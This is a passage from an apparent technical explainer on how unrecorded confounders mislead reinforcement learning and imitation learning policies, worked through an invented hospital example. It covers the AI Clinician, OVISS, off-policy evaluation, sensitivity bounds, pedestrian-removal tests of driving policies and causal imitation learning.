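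The weak point is $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which here is how often patients in state $s$ moved to state $s'$ after their clinicians chose treatment $a$. These frequencies can be the same whether a dose makes patients worse or clinicians reserve it for patients who are already getting worse. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) explains that when doctors acted on unrecorded symptoms or intuition, a model fitted to such frequencies gives wrong predictions for any policy that lacks that information.

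### A learner that stops treating

An invented one-decision example shows how much harm this can do. As in the earlier drug example, half of the patients are severely ill, the record omits severity, and the treatment helps everyone.

| Severity (not recorded) | Share of patients | Share treated by clinicians | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
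| Mild | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Of 1,000 patients, clinicians treat 400 severe cases and 100 mild ones, and 165 of those 500 die. They leave 100 severe and 400 mild cases untreated, and 90 of those 500 die. The recorded death rate is therefore 33% among treated patients and 18% among untreated patients. A model trained to maximise survival learns to withhold the treatment because it appears to cause the additional deaths.

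Deaths would then rise to 30%, compared with 25.5% under the clinicians. Treating everyone would have reduced them to 22.5%. A behavioural clone would treat half the patients regardless of severity, and 26.25% of all patients would die, only slightly more than under the clinicians. The clone does worse than the clinicians because it cannot pick out severe cases. The reinforcement learner does worse still because the clinicians' selection of severe cases makes the treatment look harmful in the data.

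### Judging a policy without using it

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results by reweighting old cases. A patient whose clinicians acted as the new policy would have acted counts for more, and a patient whose clinicians did something else counts for less or not at all. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a common version called weighted importance sampling:

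$$w_i = \prod_{k=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $s_k$ and $a_k$ are patient $i$'s recorded state and action at step $k$. The new policy would choose that action with probability $\pi$, and the clinicians with probability $\pi_b$. $T_i$ is the number of steps in the stay, $G_i$ is the patient's return, and $\hat{V}$ is the estimated value of the new policy.

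The invented hospital has only one step. To evaluate "treat nobody", treated patients get a weight of 0. According to the record, clinicians leave half of all patients untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The 90 deaths among untreated patients become 180 in 1,000, an estimated death rate of 18%. This estimate appears to confirm the learner's conclusion because the evaluation makes the same mistake.

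When the record includes severity, the same formula gives the right answer. Clinicians leave only 20% of severe cases untreated, so each of the 100 untreated severe patients gets a weight of 5. Each of the 400 untreated mild patients gets a weight of 1.25. With 50 deaths among the untreated severe patients and 40 among the untreated mild ones, the weighted total is 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 30%.

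| Policy | Estimated deaths without severity | Estimated deaths with severity | True deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| Treat everyone | 33% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The formula is valid only if nothing relevant is missing from the records. Formally, given the recorded history, the clinicians' choice of treatment must be independent of how the patient would fare under any given treatment. More of the same data cannot verify this condition, although researchers can sometimes bound the error by assuming a limit on the hidden variable's influence. The clinicians must also have had some chance of choosing every action that the new policy might take.

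Long stays add a statistical difficulty, because the weights multiply. Sun and Tang use up to 80 hours of each stay, or 20 four-hour steps. If clinicians chose the policy's dose half the time at each step, only about one full-length stay in a million would match throughout. To avoid discarding nearly everyone, Sun and Tang evaluate a softened policy that takes the recommended action 90% of the time and otherwise follows the clinicians' estimated habits. They also report the effective sample size,

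$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which shows how many patients the estimate really depends on. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4, although there are 100 patients in the data.

### Severity in the files but not at the bedside

Sometimes a confounder is recorded in the training data but unavailable to the finished system. A laboratory result may arrive too late, or a hospital may forbid using a patient's income as an input. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation.

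A common response is to delete the variable from the training data so that the two match. In the invented hospital this would bring back the false estimates of 18% and 33%. Kim and colleagues keep the variable and use it in only one half of the ratio:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\pi(A_t \mid H_t^X)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid H_t)}.$$

$A_t$ is the recorded action, $H_t$ is the full history and $H_t^X$ is the part of the history that the system will have at the bedside. The new policy cannot use severity, but the clinicians did, so the probabilities of their actions must be calculated with severity included. The "with severity" column in the table above does this, and it correctly evaluates two policies that do not use severity.

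Even when a policy is evaluated correctly, not knowing severity at the bedside can lead to more deaths. If the treatment raised deaths among mild cases from 10% to 15% instead of lowering them, the best policy would treat only severe cases, and 25% of all patients would die. A policy that cannot distinguish mild from severe cases would do best by treating everyone, and 27.5% would die, which is 2.5 percentage points more.

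Kim and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much worse a policy performs when it can use only the variables available at the bedside. They divide the records in two, use one half to train a policy with all the variables and another with only the bedside variables, and compare the two policies on the other half. A hospital could then decide whether a faster laboratory test was worth its cost. So far only proofs and simulations support the method. It also requires the records to contain every confounder, so it could have helped the invented hospital only if somebody had recorded severity.

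### The AI Clinician's critics

As evidence for the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues reported that its choices had a higher estimated value, on average, than the clinicians' choices. They also found that mortality in a separate group of patients was lowest when the doses clinicians gave matched its recommendations.

The second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a harmful policy can also produce it. The learner in the invented hospital recommends no treatment. Among patients whose clinicians also gave no treatment, 18% died, compared with 33% of those who were treated, but treating no one would have increased deaths. Patients whose care matches a policy may have been less ill in ways that the record omits.

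Before the AI Clinician appeared, three of its designers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had joined 16 other researchers in writing *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to judge policies learned from such records. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients and asked whether it had learned optimal strategies. One of their objections, Sun and Tang report, was that four-hour blocks can miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. The AI Clinician's designers responded to published reviews in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), where they gave further details and maintained that its recommendations were useful.

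### How long should a step be?

Grouping hospital records into four-hour blocks can hide evidence that a treatment worked. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 1:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 1:30, and the pressure is normal again by 3:00. A single block from noon to 4:00 would show a slightly low average pressure and a high dose, but not that the pressure recovered after the drug was given.

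Most researchers kept the four-hour step anyway. Ten of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only that step. To test whether step length mattered, Sun and Tang trained policies on the same MIMIC-III patients with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They converted each policy's actions between step lengths so that they could test all the policies on the same versions of the data.

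Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall when training used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. The pattern was different with another common training set-up, so the study does not establish one correct step length. Shorter steps also make the importance weights vary more, because an 80-hour stay becomes 80 decisions with one-hour steps, instead of 20 with four-hour steps. Sun and Tang scored every policy by off-policy evaluation on hospital records, so a confounder missing from those records could have distorted all the scores.

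### Treatments too rare to assess

A learning algorithm that selects the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to favour treatments with little evidence. If only two patients in a given clinical state received a very high dose and both survived, the recorded survival rate is 100%. Designers can exclude such cases, but then they must assume what would have happened.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much depends on that assumption in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator built from MIMIC-III. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of these occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the other 87%, the default setting treats the rare action as working as well as the average of the common actions in the same state. An alternative, pessimistic setting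 makes every rare action lead to death.

| Policy | Survival if rare actions are fatal | Survival if rare actions are average | Highest survival the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common actions | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| A learned policy free to use rare actions | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Clinicians | 42% | 78% | 89% |
| Random choice among all actions | 1% | 78% | nearly 100% |

With the default setting, choosing treatments at random looks about as good as the care clinicians gave. This is an artefact of the assumption, since a random policy takes a rare action in 99% of stays. The wide range for clinicians is also partly artificial, because hospitals know how many of their patients survived.

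Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range of values for each policy and ranking one policy above another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Among comparisons in which at least one policy used rare actions, 6.6% passed this test. The share rose to 46.3% when rare actions were assumed to have no hidden benefit, meaning that they are no better than the average of the common ones. Allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced the share to 24.9%. Published rankings of such policies may therefore reflect the simulator's default more than the patients' records.

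They also tested the method on an artificial sepsis simulator with known rules. None of the 152,237 rankings that passed was wrong when the method had the exact probabilities for common actions, but about one in ten was wrong when it estimated those probabilities from data. The ranges also assume that the recorded effects of common treatments are their true effects. In the invented hospital, both treating and not treating are common, so the range for each policy would shrink to a single, wrong number.

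*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that limits the search by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions suggests several of the 25 dose combinations, and a separate model trained on outcomes picks one. For MIMIC-III patients excluded from training, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' on the study's own scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Staying close to clinicians' habits reduces the reliance on rare treatments, though Pei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee enough records for every recommendation. The policy, published eight years after the AI Clinician, was still tested only on past records.

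### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent study since the AI Clinician, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers a narrower decision, when to start the drug vasopressin. In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, but guidelines give little advice on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start it.

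The team used records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The state included vital signs, laboratory results and current treatment. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and an organ-failure score. The team then compared the policy with clinicians' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
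|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Off-policy evaluation favoured the learned policy by 31 points of reward (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeded a fixed level, did worse than the clinicians.

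The adjustment cannot account for variables missing from the data. The records the team used did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed or drained it. Such facts influence treatment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, an experiment in a simulated hospital room, physicians were more cautious with fluid and vasopressors for a patient whose infection had damaged the heart valves.

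Kalimouttou and colleagues estimate that a hidden variable could explain the whole association if it was linked to both agreement with the policy and mortality by a factor of about 1.46 each. Severity in the invented hospital has much stronger effects, multiplying the chance of treatment by four and the chance of death without treatment by five. The real study adjusted for many signs of severity, so only what those signs miss could explain the association. Still, a factor of 1.46 is not large for something like the source of an infection.

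The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist, such as one between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. None was statistically significant, but the test was imprecise (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), so they could have missed a bias as large as the main result.

The association with mortality also depended on design choices. It was no longer significant with two-hour steps or when every part of the reward had equal weight, and it weakened when later rewards counted for less. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour, so there is little direct evidence about exact timing.

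Doctors who assessed OVISS were interested but cautious. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show at most a small effect on deaths (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls the benefit in OVISS larger than expected, but adds that timing may matter in ways those trials could not detect. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes differences in survival mainly to how ill patients were when they started the drug, and less to the exact timing. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

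### Trials with patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their policy to treat patients. Randomisation solves the problem in the invented hospital because, if chance decides who gets the treatment, severe cases are on average equally common in both groups, even if no one records severity.

Researchers have begun preparing the AI Clinician for such a trial. In 2018, Imperial College London announced plans to test it in British hospitals. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier stage, in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for real patients without using them in care. The next stage was to run the system live at the bedsides of about 64 patients in four intensive care units, as preparation for a large randomised trial. A copy of the registry entry lists the study's status as unknown and its last update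 as February 2023, four months before the study was due to finish. No results from a randomised trial of the AI Clinician or the OVISS policy appear to be public.

Such a trial would test the doctors' response as well as the policy. In the simulated hospital room, physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. A policy that doctors often override might have little effect on patients, whether it is good or bad.

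Researchers have run randomised trials of other kinds of AI in intensive care. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials of AI or other decision software up to November 2025. Eight reported improvements in some aspect of care, such as earlier recognition of decline, but only two reported fewer deaths. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, which raise alarms but do not choose doses. Clinical Trials Arena describes another trial, with 66 doctors and 301 patients, in which a language model gave feedback on how well doctors followed a standard sepsis protocol. People wrote that protocol, so the trial did not test a policy learned from records.

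The trial closest to OVISS does not use AI. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, or VASSPR. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between recommending that doctors start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending that they wait until 0.4. The order in which each hospital began was random. Doctors could depart from the recommendation, but the analysis compares all patients by the recommendation in force when they entered the trial.

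Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and BiotechHunter lists July 2026 as the completion date for the main outcome, but the results do not appear to be public yet. If the lower threshold saves lives, the trial will support OVISS's general advice to start earlier, but it will not show that the learned policy chooses the right hour for each patient, because a nurse could apply either threshold without a computer.

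## Tests that reveal dependence on hidden variables

Developers usually check a model on held-out records, which they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but not whether it depends on a hidden variable, because the held-out records lack that variable too.

In the invented hospital where nobody recorded severity, 33% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients died. Imagine a second hospital that decides by coin toss whom to treat, where the treatment is harmful and the two death rates come out the same. Treating everyone would cut overall deaths from 25.5% to 22.5% at the first hospital and raise them from 25.5% to 33% at the second. Yet the two sets of records are identical, so any model gets the same held-out score at both. In symbols, the score of a model $f$ is

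$$\sum_{o,a,y} \ell\bigl(f(o,a),y\bigr)\,P(o,a,y), \qquad P(o,a,y)=\sum_u P(o,a,y,u),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $a$ the action, $y$ the outcome, $u$ the hidden variable and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The sum over $u$ removes the hidden variable before the scoring begins, and a different penalty will not bring it back.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts a real example involving hormone therapy for menopause. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a randomised trial that ran in parallel, heart disease rose among the treated women, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better, and that the study did not fully record these habits. Testing the finding on a held-out tenth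 of the observational records would only have confirmed the 40–50% reduction.

A useful test must add information that the records don't contain. A randomised trial does so most directly, but it is slow and sometimes unethical. Researchers used a simpler test on a sepsis model, scoring only the predictions it made before treatment. They could do this because they knew which clue to remove. Engineers can do something similar with images.

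### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

If a driving policy yields to pedestrians, deleting a pedestrian from its camera image should change its plan. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, three of them vision-language-action models. They made two edited copies of each real photograph. In one, software removed a pedestrian near the car's path and filled in the background. The other kept the pedestrian but darkened and tinted the whole image to resemble night. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in all the originals, in 8.5% of the copies where the pedestrian had been removed and in 89.9% of the darkened copies.

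Each policy then planned the next 2.5 seconds of driving from each version. The difference between two plans $X$ and $Y$ is the average distance between the car's planned positions at the same moments:

$$\bar{D}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\lVert X_t-Y_t\rVert .$$

Because a plan can move without giving the pedestrian more room, Yang and colleagues counted a response as genuine avoidance only if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance, both averaged over the plan. Where they had a plan for the darkened image, the pedestrian also had to move the plan further than the change in lighting did.

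In most of the 246 scenes, the real car was standing still, so staying put was correct and revealed little. The team therefore ran every scene again with the policies' speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Six policies, 246 scenes and three speeds give 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian in view passed within a metre of where the pedestrian was about to be. Seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan in those cases, but only 15 responses (1.9%) were genuine avoidance. The median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for any policy.

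The team also tested the policies on a separate set of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The collision columns in the table compare each plan with the path the pedestrian really took.

| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Effect of removing the pedestrian (effect of lighting = 1) | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
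| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

The models' collision rates were almost the same whether or not they could see the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive mostly avoided pedestrians because it planned to drive only half as far as the human had. AutoVLA had the smallest open-loop error of the six models, averaging 0.68 metres from the human's route with the pedestrian visible and 0.66 metres with the pedestrian removed. A buyer comparing open-loop errors would have picked AutoVLA without learning whether it yields to pedestrians.

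All six policies reacted more to the lighting than to the pedestrian. Some reaction to darkness is reasonable, since careful drivers slow down at night, but three of the policies planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, DiffusionDrive by 37%, and their plans passed closer to the pedestrian. Comparing the size of the two reactions is a little unfair, because the lighting edit changed the whole image and hid the pedestrian from the detection program in a tenth of cases. The more worrying result is that the policies showed almost no avoidance of the pedestrian.

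That result comes from an open-loop test, so it does not show that these policies would run people over. A real car replans many times a second and might brake later. But the pedestrians near the car's path in the Boston and Singapore scenes were mostly 5 to 15 metres ahead. A car moving at 8 metres per second covers that distance in less than two seconds, so a good 2.5-second plan should already include the braking.

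The imposed speeds are a more serious weakness. They pair a speed of 8 metres per second with a picture taken from a stationary car, and AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 also use earlier frames, which may contradict that speed. A policy that relies on its speed reading, as the stalled cars in Codevilla and colleagues' study did, might keep driving whatever the picture showed. At the recorded speeds alone, there was one case of avoidance in 53, again 1.9%, but the sample is very small. SimLingo was trained only in a simulator and tested here on real photographs, so its poor results partly reflect that change.

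The test is easy to repeat. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show that lighting influences every policy more than the pedestrian does. Finding out whether seeing a pedestrian makes a policy any safer can take hundreds of frames, because few of them call for a reaction. Before analysing the Singapore scenes, the team wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston ones. Four held, including the one about lighting, but many of the exact values were different in Singapore.

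Closed-loop testing would answer the main objection, but some simulators are now learned from recordings and have faults of their own. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examined TrafficBots V1.5, a learned simulator that normally controls every vehicle in a scene. When one car repeated its recorded path instead, the simulated traffic became markedly less realistic in about a quarter of 4,393 scenarios. In one of them, the recorded car stopped as the light turned yellow and the simulated car behind drove into it, so a policy trained in such a simulator could learn not to stop.

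Editing also works only for variables that someone has thought of and that appear in the input. For example, researchers can't edit tail lights in drone footage that doesn't show them.

### How strong would the hidden variable have to be?

When a variable is missing altogether, an analyst can still ask how strongly it would have to influence the recorded decisions to overturn a conclusion. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, makes this question precise. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients with record $x$ who received the treatment, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those who also have the hidden value $u$. The model assumes that knowing $u$ changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

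$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\leq\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\leq\;\Gamma .$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding, and a larger $\Gamma$ allows more of it. In the invented hospital, clinicians treated half of all patients, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1. They treated 80% of severe cases (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4). Both odds differ from the recorded odds by a factor of 4, so the correct $\Gamma$ is 4.

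Without severity, off-policy evaluation gives every patient a weight of $\tilde{W} = 1/0.5 = 2$. Kallus and Zhou show that under the model the true weight must lie in the range

$$1+\frac{\tilde{W}-1}{\Gamma}\;\leq\; W\;\leq\; 1+\Gamma(\tilde{W}-1),$$

which here runs from 1.25 to 5. Nobody knows which patients should have which weight, so the analyst tries the extremes. Of the 500 treated patients, 165 died. Giving the highest weight to those who died and the lowest to the survivors yields the highest possible death rate for "treat everyone":

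$$\frac{165\times 5}{165\times 5+335\times 1.25}\approx 66\%.$$

Swapping the weights gives the lowest, 11%. The same calculation for the 500 untreated patients, of whom 90 died, gives 5% to 47%.

| Policy | Death rate in the record | Simple bounds | Tighter bounds | True death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 18% | 5–47% | 11–45% | 30% |
| Treat everyone | 33% | 11–66% | 21–58% | 22.5% |

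The tighter bounds use an idea from Dorn and Guo's *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021), which shows that the simple bounds allow weights that contradict the record. The 500 treated patients must represent all 1,000, so their weights should add up to 1,000, but in the 66% scenario they add up to 1,244. Ruling out such combinations lowers the limit to 58%. The bounds tighten more when the record contains good predictors of the outcome, because the weights must then also reproduce the mix of patients. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) criticizes Kallus and Zhou's bounds for the same reason and offers narrower ones for learned policies.

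Even the tighter ranges overlap, so nobody can rank the two policies from these records. This result is disappointing, but much better than the confident and wrong advice to treat nobody.

The analyst can also find the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the ranking fails. For patients whose recorded chance of treatment is $e$, the weight of a treated patient can shrink to $e+(1-e)/\Gamma$ of its recorded value, and the weight of an untreated patient can grow by a factor of $(1-e)+\Gamma e$. The second expression is $\Gamma$ times the first, so a hidden variable can change the ratio of the two death rates by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. In the hospital that ratio is 33/18, or 1.83. The record's ranking would hold if knowing severity changed the odds of treatment by a factor of less than 1.83.

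The calculation cannot supply $\Gamma$ itself. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice of $\Gamma$ to policymakers' prior beliefs. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, seeing how much the odds of treatment change, and asking whether an unrecorded variable could matter as much. In the hormone therapy data, recorded variables other than strong predictors such as age changed the odds by a factor of at most about 1.2.

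The heart disease result is a hard test for this advice. It takes a factor of at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, to reduce a 40% reduction to no effect, and a factor of at least 2 for a 50% reduction. An analyst who had settled on 1.2 would have concluded that hidden confounding could not explain the protective effect, but the trial found the opposite effect. Differences between the women in the two studies may explain part of the gap. If confounding explains most of it, though, the unrecorded habits mattered more than nearly all the recorded variables.

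Bounds become much less useful when a patient's treatment involves many decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which the treatment does nothing at all and a hidden trait, present in half of patients, decides who survives. Suppose that at each decision clinicians treat 59% of the patients with the trait and 41% of those without it. This is a mild bias, with a factor of 2 between the odds for the two groups. Over $T$ decisions, patients with the trait are

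$$2^{T/2}$$

times as likely as the others to receive the treatment every time. With 20 decisions, the factor is 1,024. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would credit "always treat" with 99.9% survival, although the true figure is 50%.

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In a sepsis simulator, they made a hidden variable change the odds of that decision by a factor of 5. Their bounds correctly ranked immediate antibiotics above none until the assumed factor reached 5.6, whereas simple bounds stopped doing so at 1.75. The assumption may suit antibiotics, but it suits the AI Clinician's repeated choices of fluid and vasopressor doses much less, because doctors and nurses keep noticing things at the bedside that nobody records.

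### Estimating how much the record leaves out

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for signs of missing information in the decisions themselves. In their introductory example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the record omits blood pressure. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded actions to the goal they seem to serve, might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. It is equally possible that the doctors were right and the record is incomplete. Benac and colleagues, who work at Harvard, choose to trust the doctors. They then look for the smallest amount of unrecorded context that would make the doctors' actions look optimal:

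$$\min_{z,\theta}\sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\bigl\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\bigr\rVert\leq\zeta .$$

Here $x_{nt}$ and $a_{nt}$ are the recorded observation and action for patient $n$ at time $t$, $r_\theta$ is the inferred goal, and $\pi^*_{r_\theta}$ is the best policy for pursuing it. $z_n$ is the context added for patient $n$, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the analyst will tolerate. The size of $z_n$ must be penalised, because a context that listed everything the doctor did would explain any behaviour.

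The method first fits one goal for all patients, using only the recorded variables. It then holds that goal fixed and gives each patient a set of bonuses and penalties that make particular treatments more or less attractive in particular conditions. The size of the context is the sum of the absolute values of these bonuses and penalties.

The size increased with the amount of hidden information in simulated navigation tasks, where the demonstrator turned left or right according to an instruction that the learner did not receive. It was 1.2 for one instruction and one turn, 1.1 when one instruction covered two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own instruction. Benac and colleagues then varied how many of the recorded variables they withheld in a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions and in real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care.

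| Setting | What the learner received | Actions matched without added context | Actions matched with it | Size of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy simulator | All but the least predictive variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
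| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In both settings, the context grew as the learner lost useful variables. In intensive care, losing weakly predictive variables made almost no difference, as one would hope from a measure of relevant information. In the chemotherapy simulator, the adjustments were also largest around the months when the first stage had predicted treatment badly, so the method can indicate where the record lacks information. The sizes have no natural unit and depend on the method's settings, so 5.63 and 0.54 do not show that the hospital's files are ten times as incomplete as the simulator's.

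The most important intensive-care figure is 5.63. Even with 14 clinical variables, the method needed about 40% as much added context as it did with only the time. If the Harvard team's assumption is right, the database lacked much of the information that guided the clinicians.

Benac and colleagues report that matched actions rose from 63.2% to 89.4%, compared with 50–60% for the strongest earlier methods. The rise is less impressive than it looks because they fit each patient's context to the same actions it is then used to explain. Each context has 120 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of 30 kinds of condition and four possible actions, while an average stay in the data has about 60 hourly decisions. The penalty on size keeps most of these numbers small, but a term this flexible could also fit inconsistency in the actions.

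The method therefore depends heavily on the clinicians being near-optimal. Suppose the doctors in the blood-pressure example had picked treatment A for a random quarter of their patients. The record of that decision would look the same, and the method would report the same amount of missing information even though none was missing. Differences in habit between doctors would have a similar effect. The simulations do not test this because their demonstrators were designed to be experts.

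Outcomes can help show whether experts' decisions draw on hidden information or just vary at random. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. A standard risk score uses nine facts about such patients. The team formed 1,000 pairs that matched on all nine, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap should correct a mistake about as often as it creates one. Swapping made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. The doctors were clearly using something that the score lacked, though the test did not assume that they used it well.

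The doctors seem to have used the recorded facts rather poorly. They admitted 86% of patients and were right in 55% of cases, counting an admission as right if the patient went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80% and been right in 60%. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital anxious to avoid missing a serious bleed might still prefer the doctors, so the comparison doesn't prove that they chose badly. But it does show that doctors can have useful private knowledge and still make doubtful decisions, and the Harvard method would attribute the whole discrepancy to missing information.

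Alur and colleagues' test requires that the decision not change the outcome used to judge it. Their setting comes close to meeting this condition, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure. Decisions to give vasopressors don't meet it, because the drug is supposed to change the patient's outcome. If it works, the treated patients may do as well as the untreated ones, and swapping the decisions would then suggest that the doctors had known nothing.

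## Training methods that allow for hidden variables

The surest way to deal with a hidden variable is to record it, but engineers often have to work with existing records. Several training methods can limit the errors that result, though each requires something that ordinary behavioral cloning does not, such as a causal diagram or a demonstrator who can still answer questions.

### An ant robot with an unreliable compass

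*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, published in July 2026 by a team at Columbia University, uses a simulated robot called the ant, which has eight joints and must walk through a maze to a goal. The demonstrator is a program that receives the direction the ant's body faces, and the learner receives a compass reading instead. An unrecorded wind pushes the ant and deflects the compass.

Suppose that during the recordings the wind usually deflects the needle 20 degrees to the east. The demonstrator then walks north while the compass reads 20 degrees, and a clone learns that this reading means "straight on". If the wind later deflects the needle 20 degrees to the west, the clone turns 40 degrees to the right, possibly into a wall.

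In the causal diagram, arrows run into the compass reading $W$ from the heading $O$ and the wind $U$, but no arrow leaves it. The compass influences neither the demonstrator's action $X$ nor the result $Y$. Using it does harm because a fixed reading ties the heading to the wind: if the needle shows 20 degrees and the ant faces north, the wind must account for the difference. This opens the route

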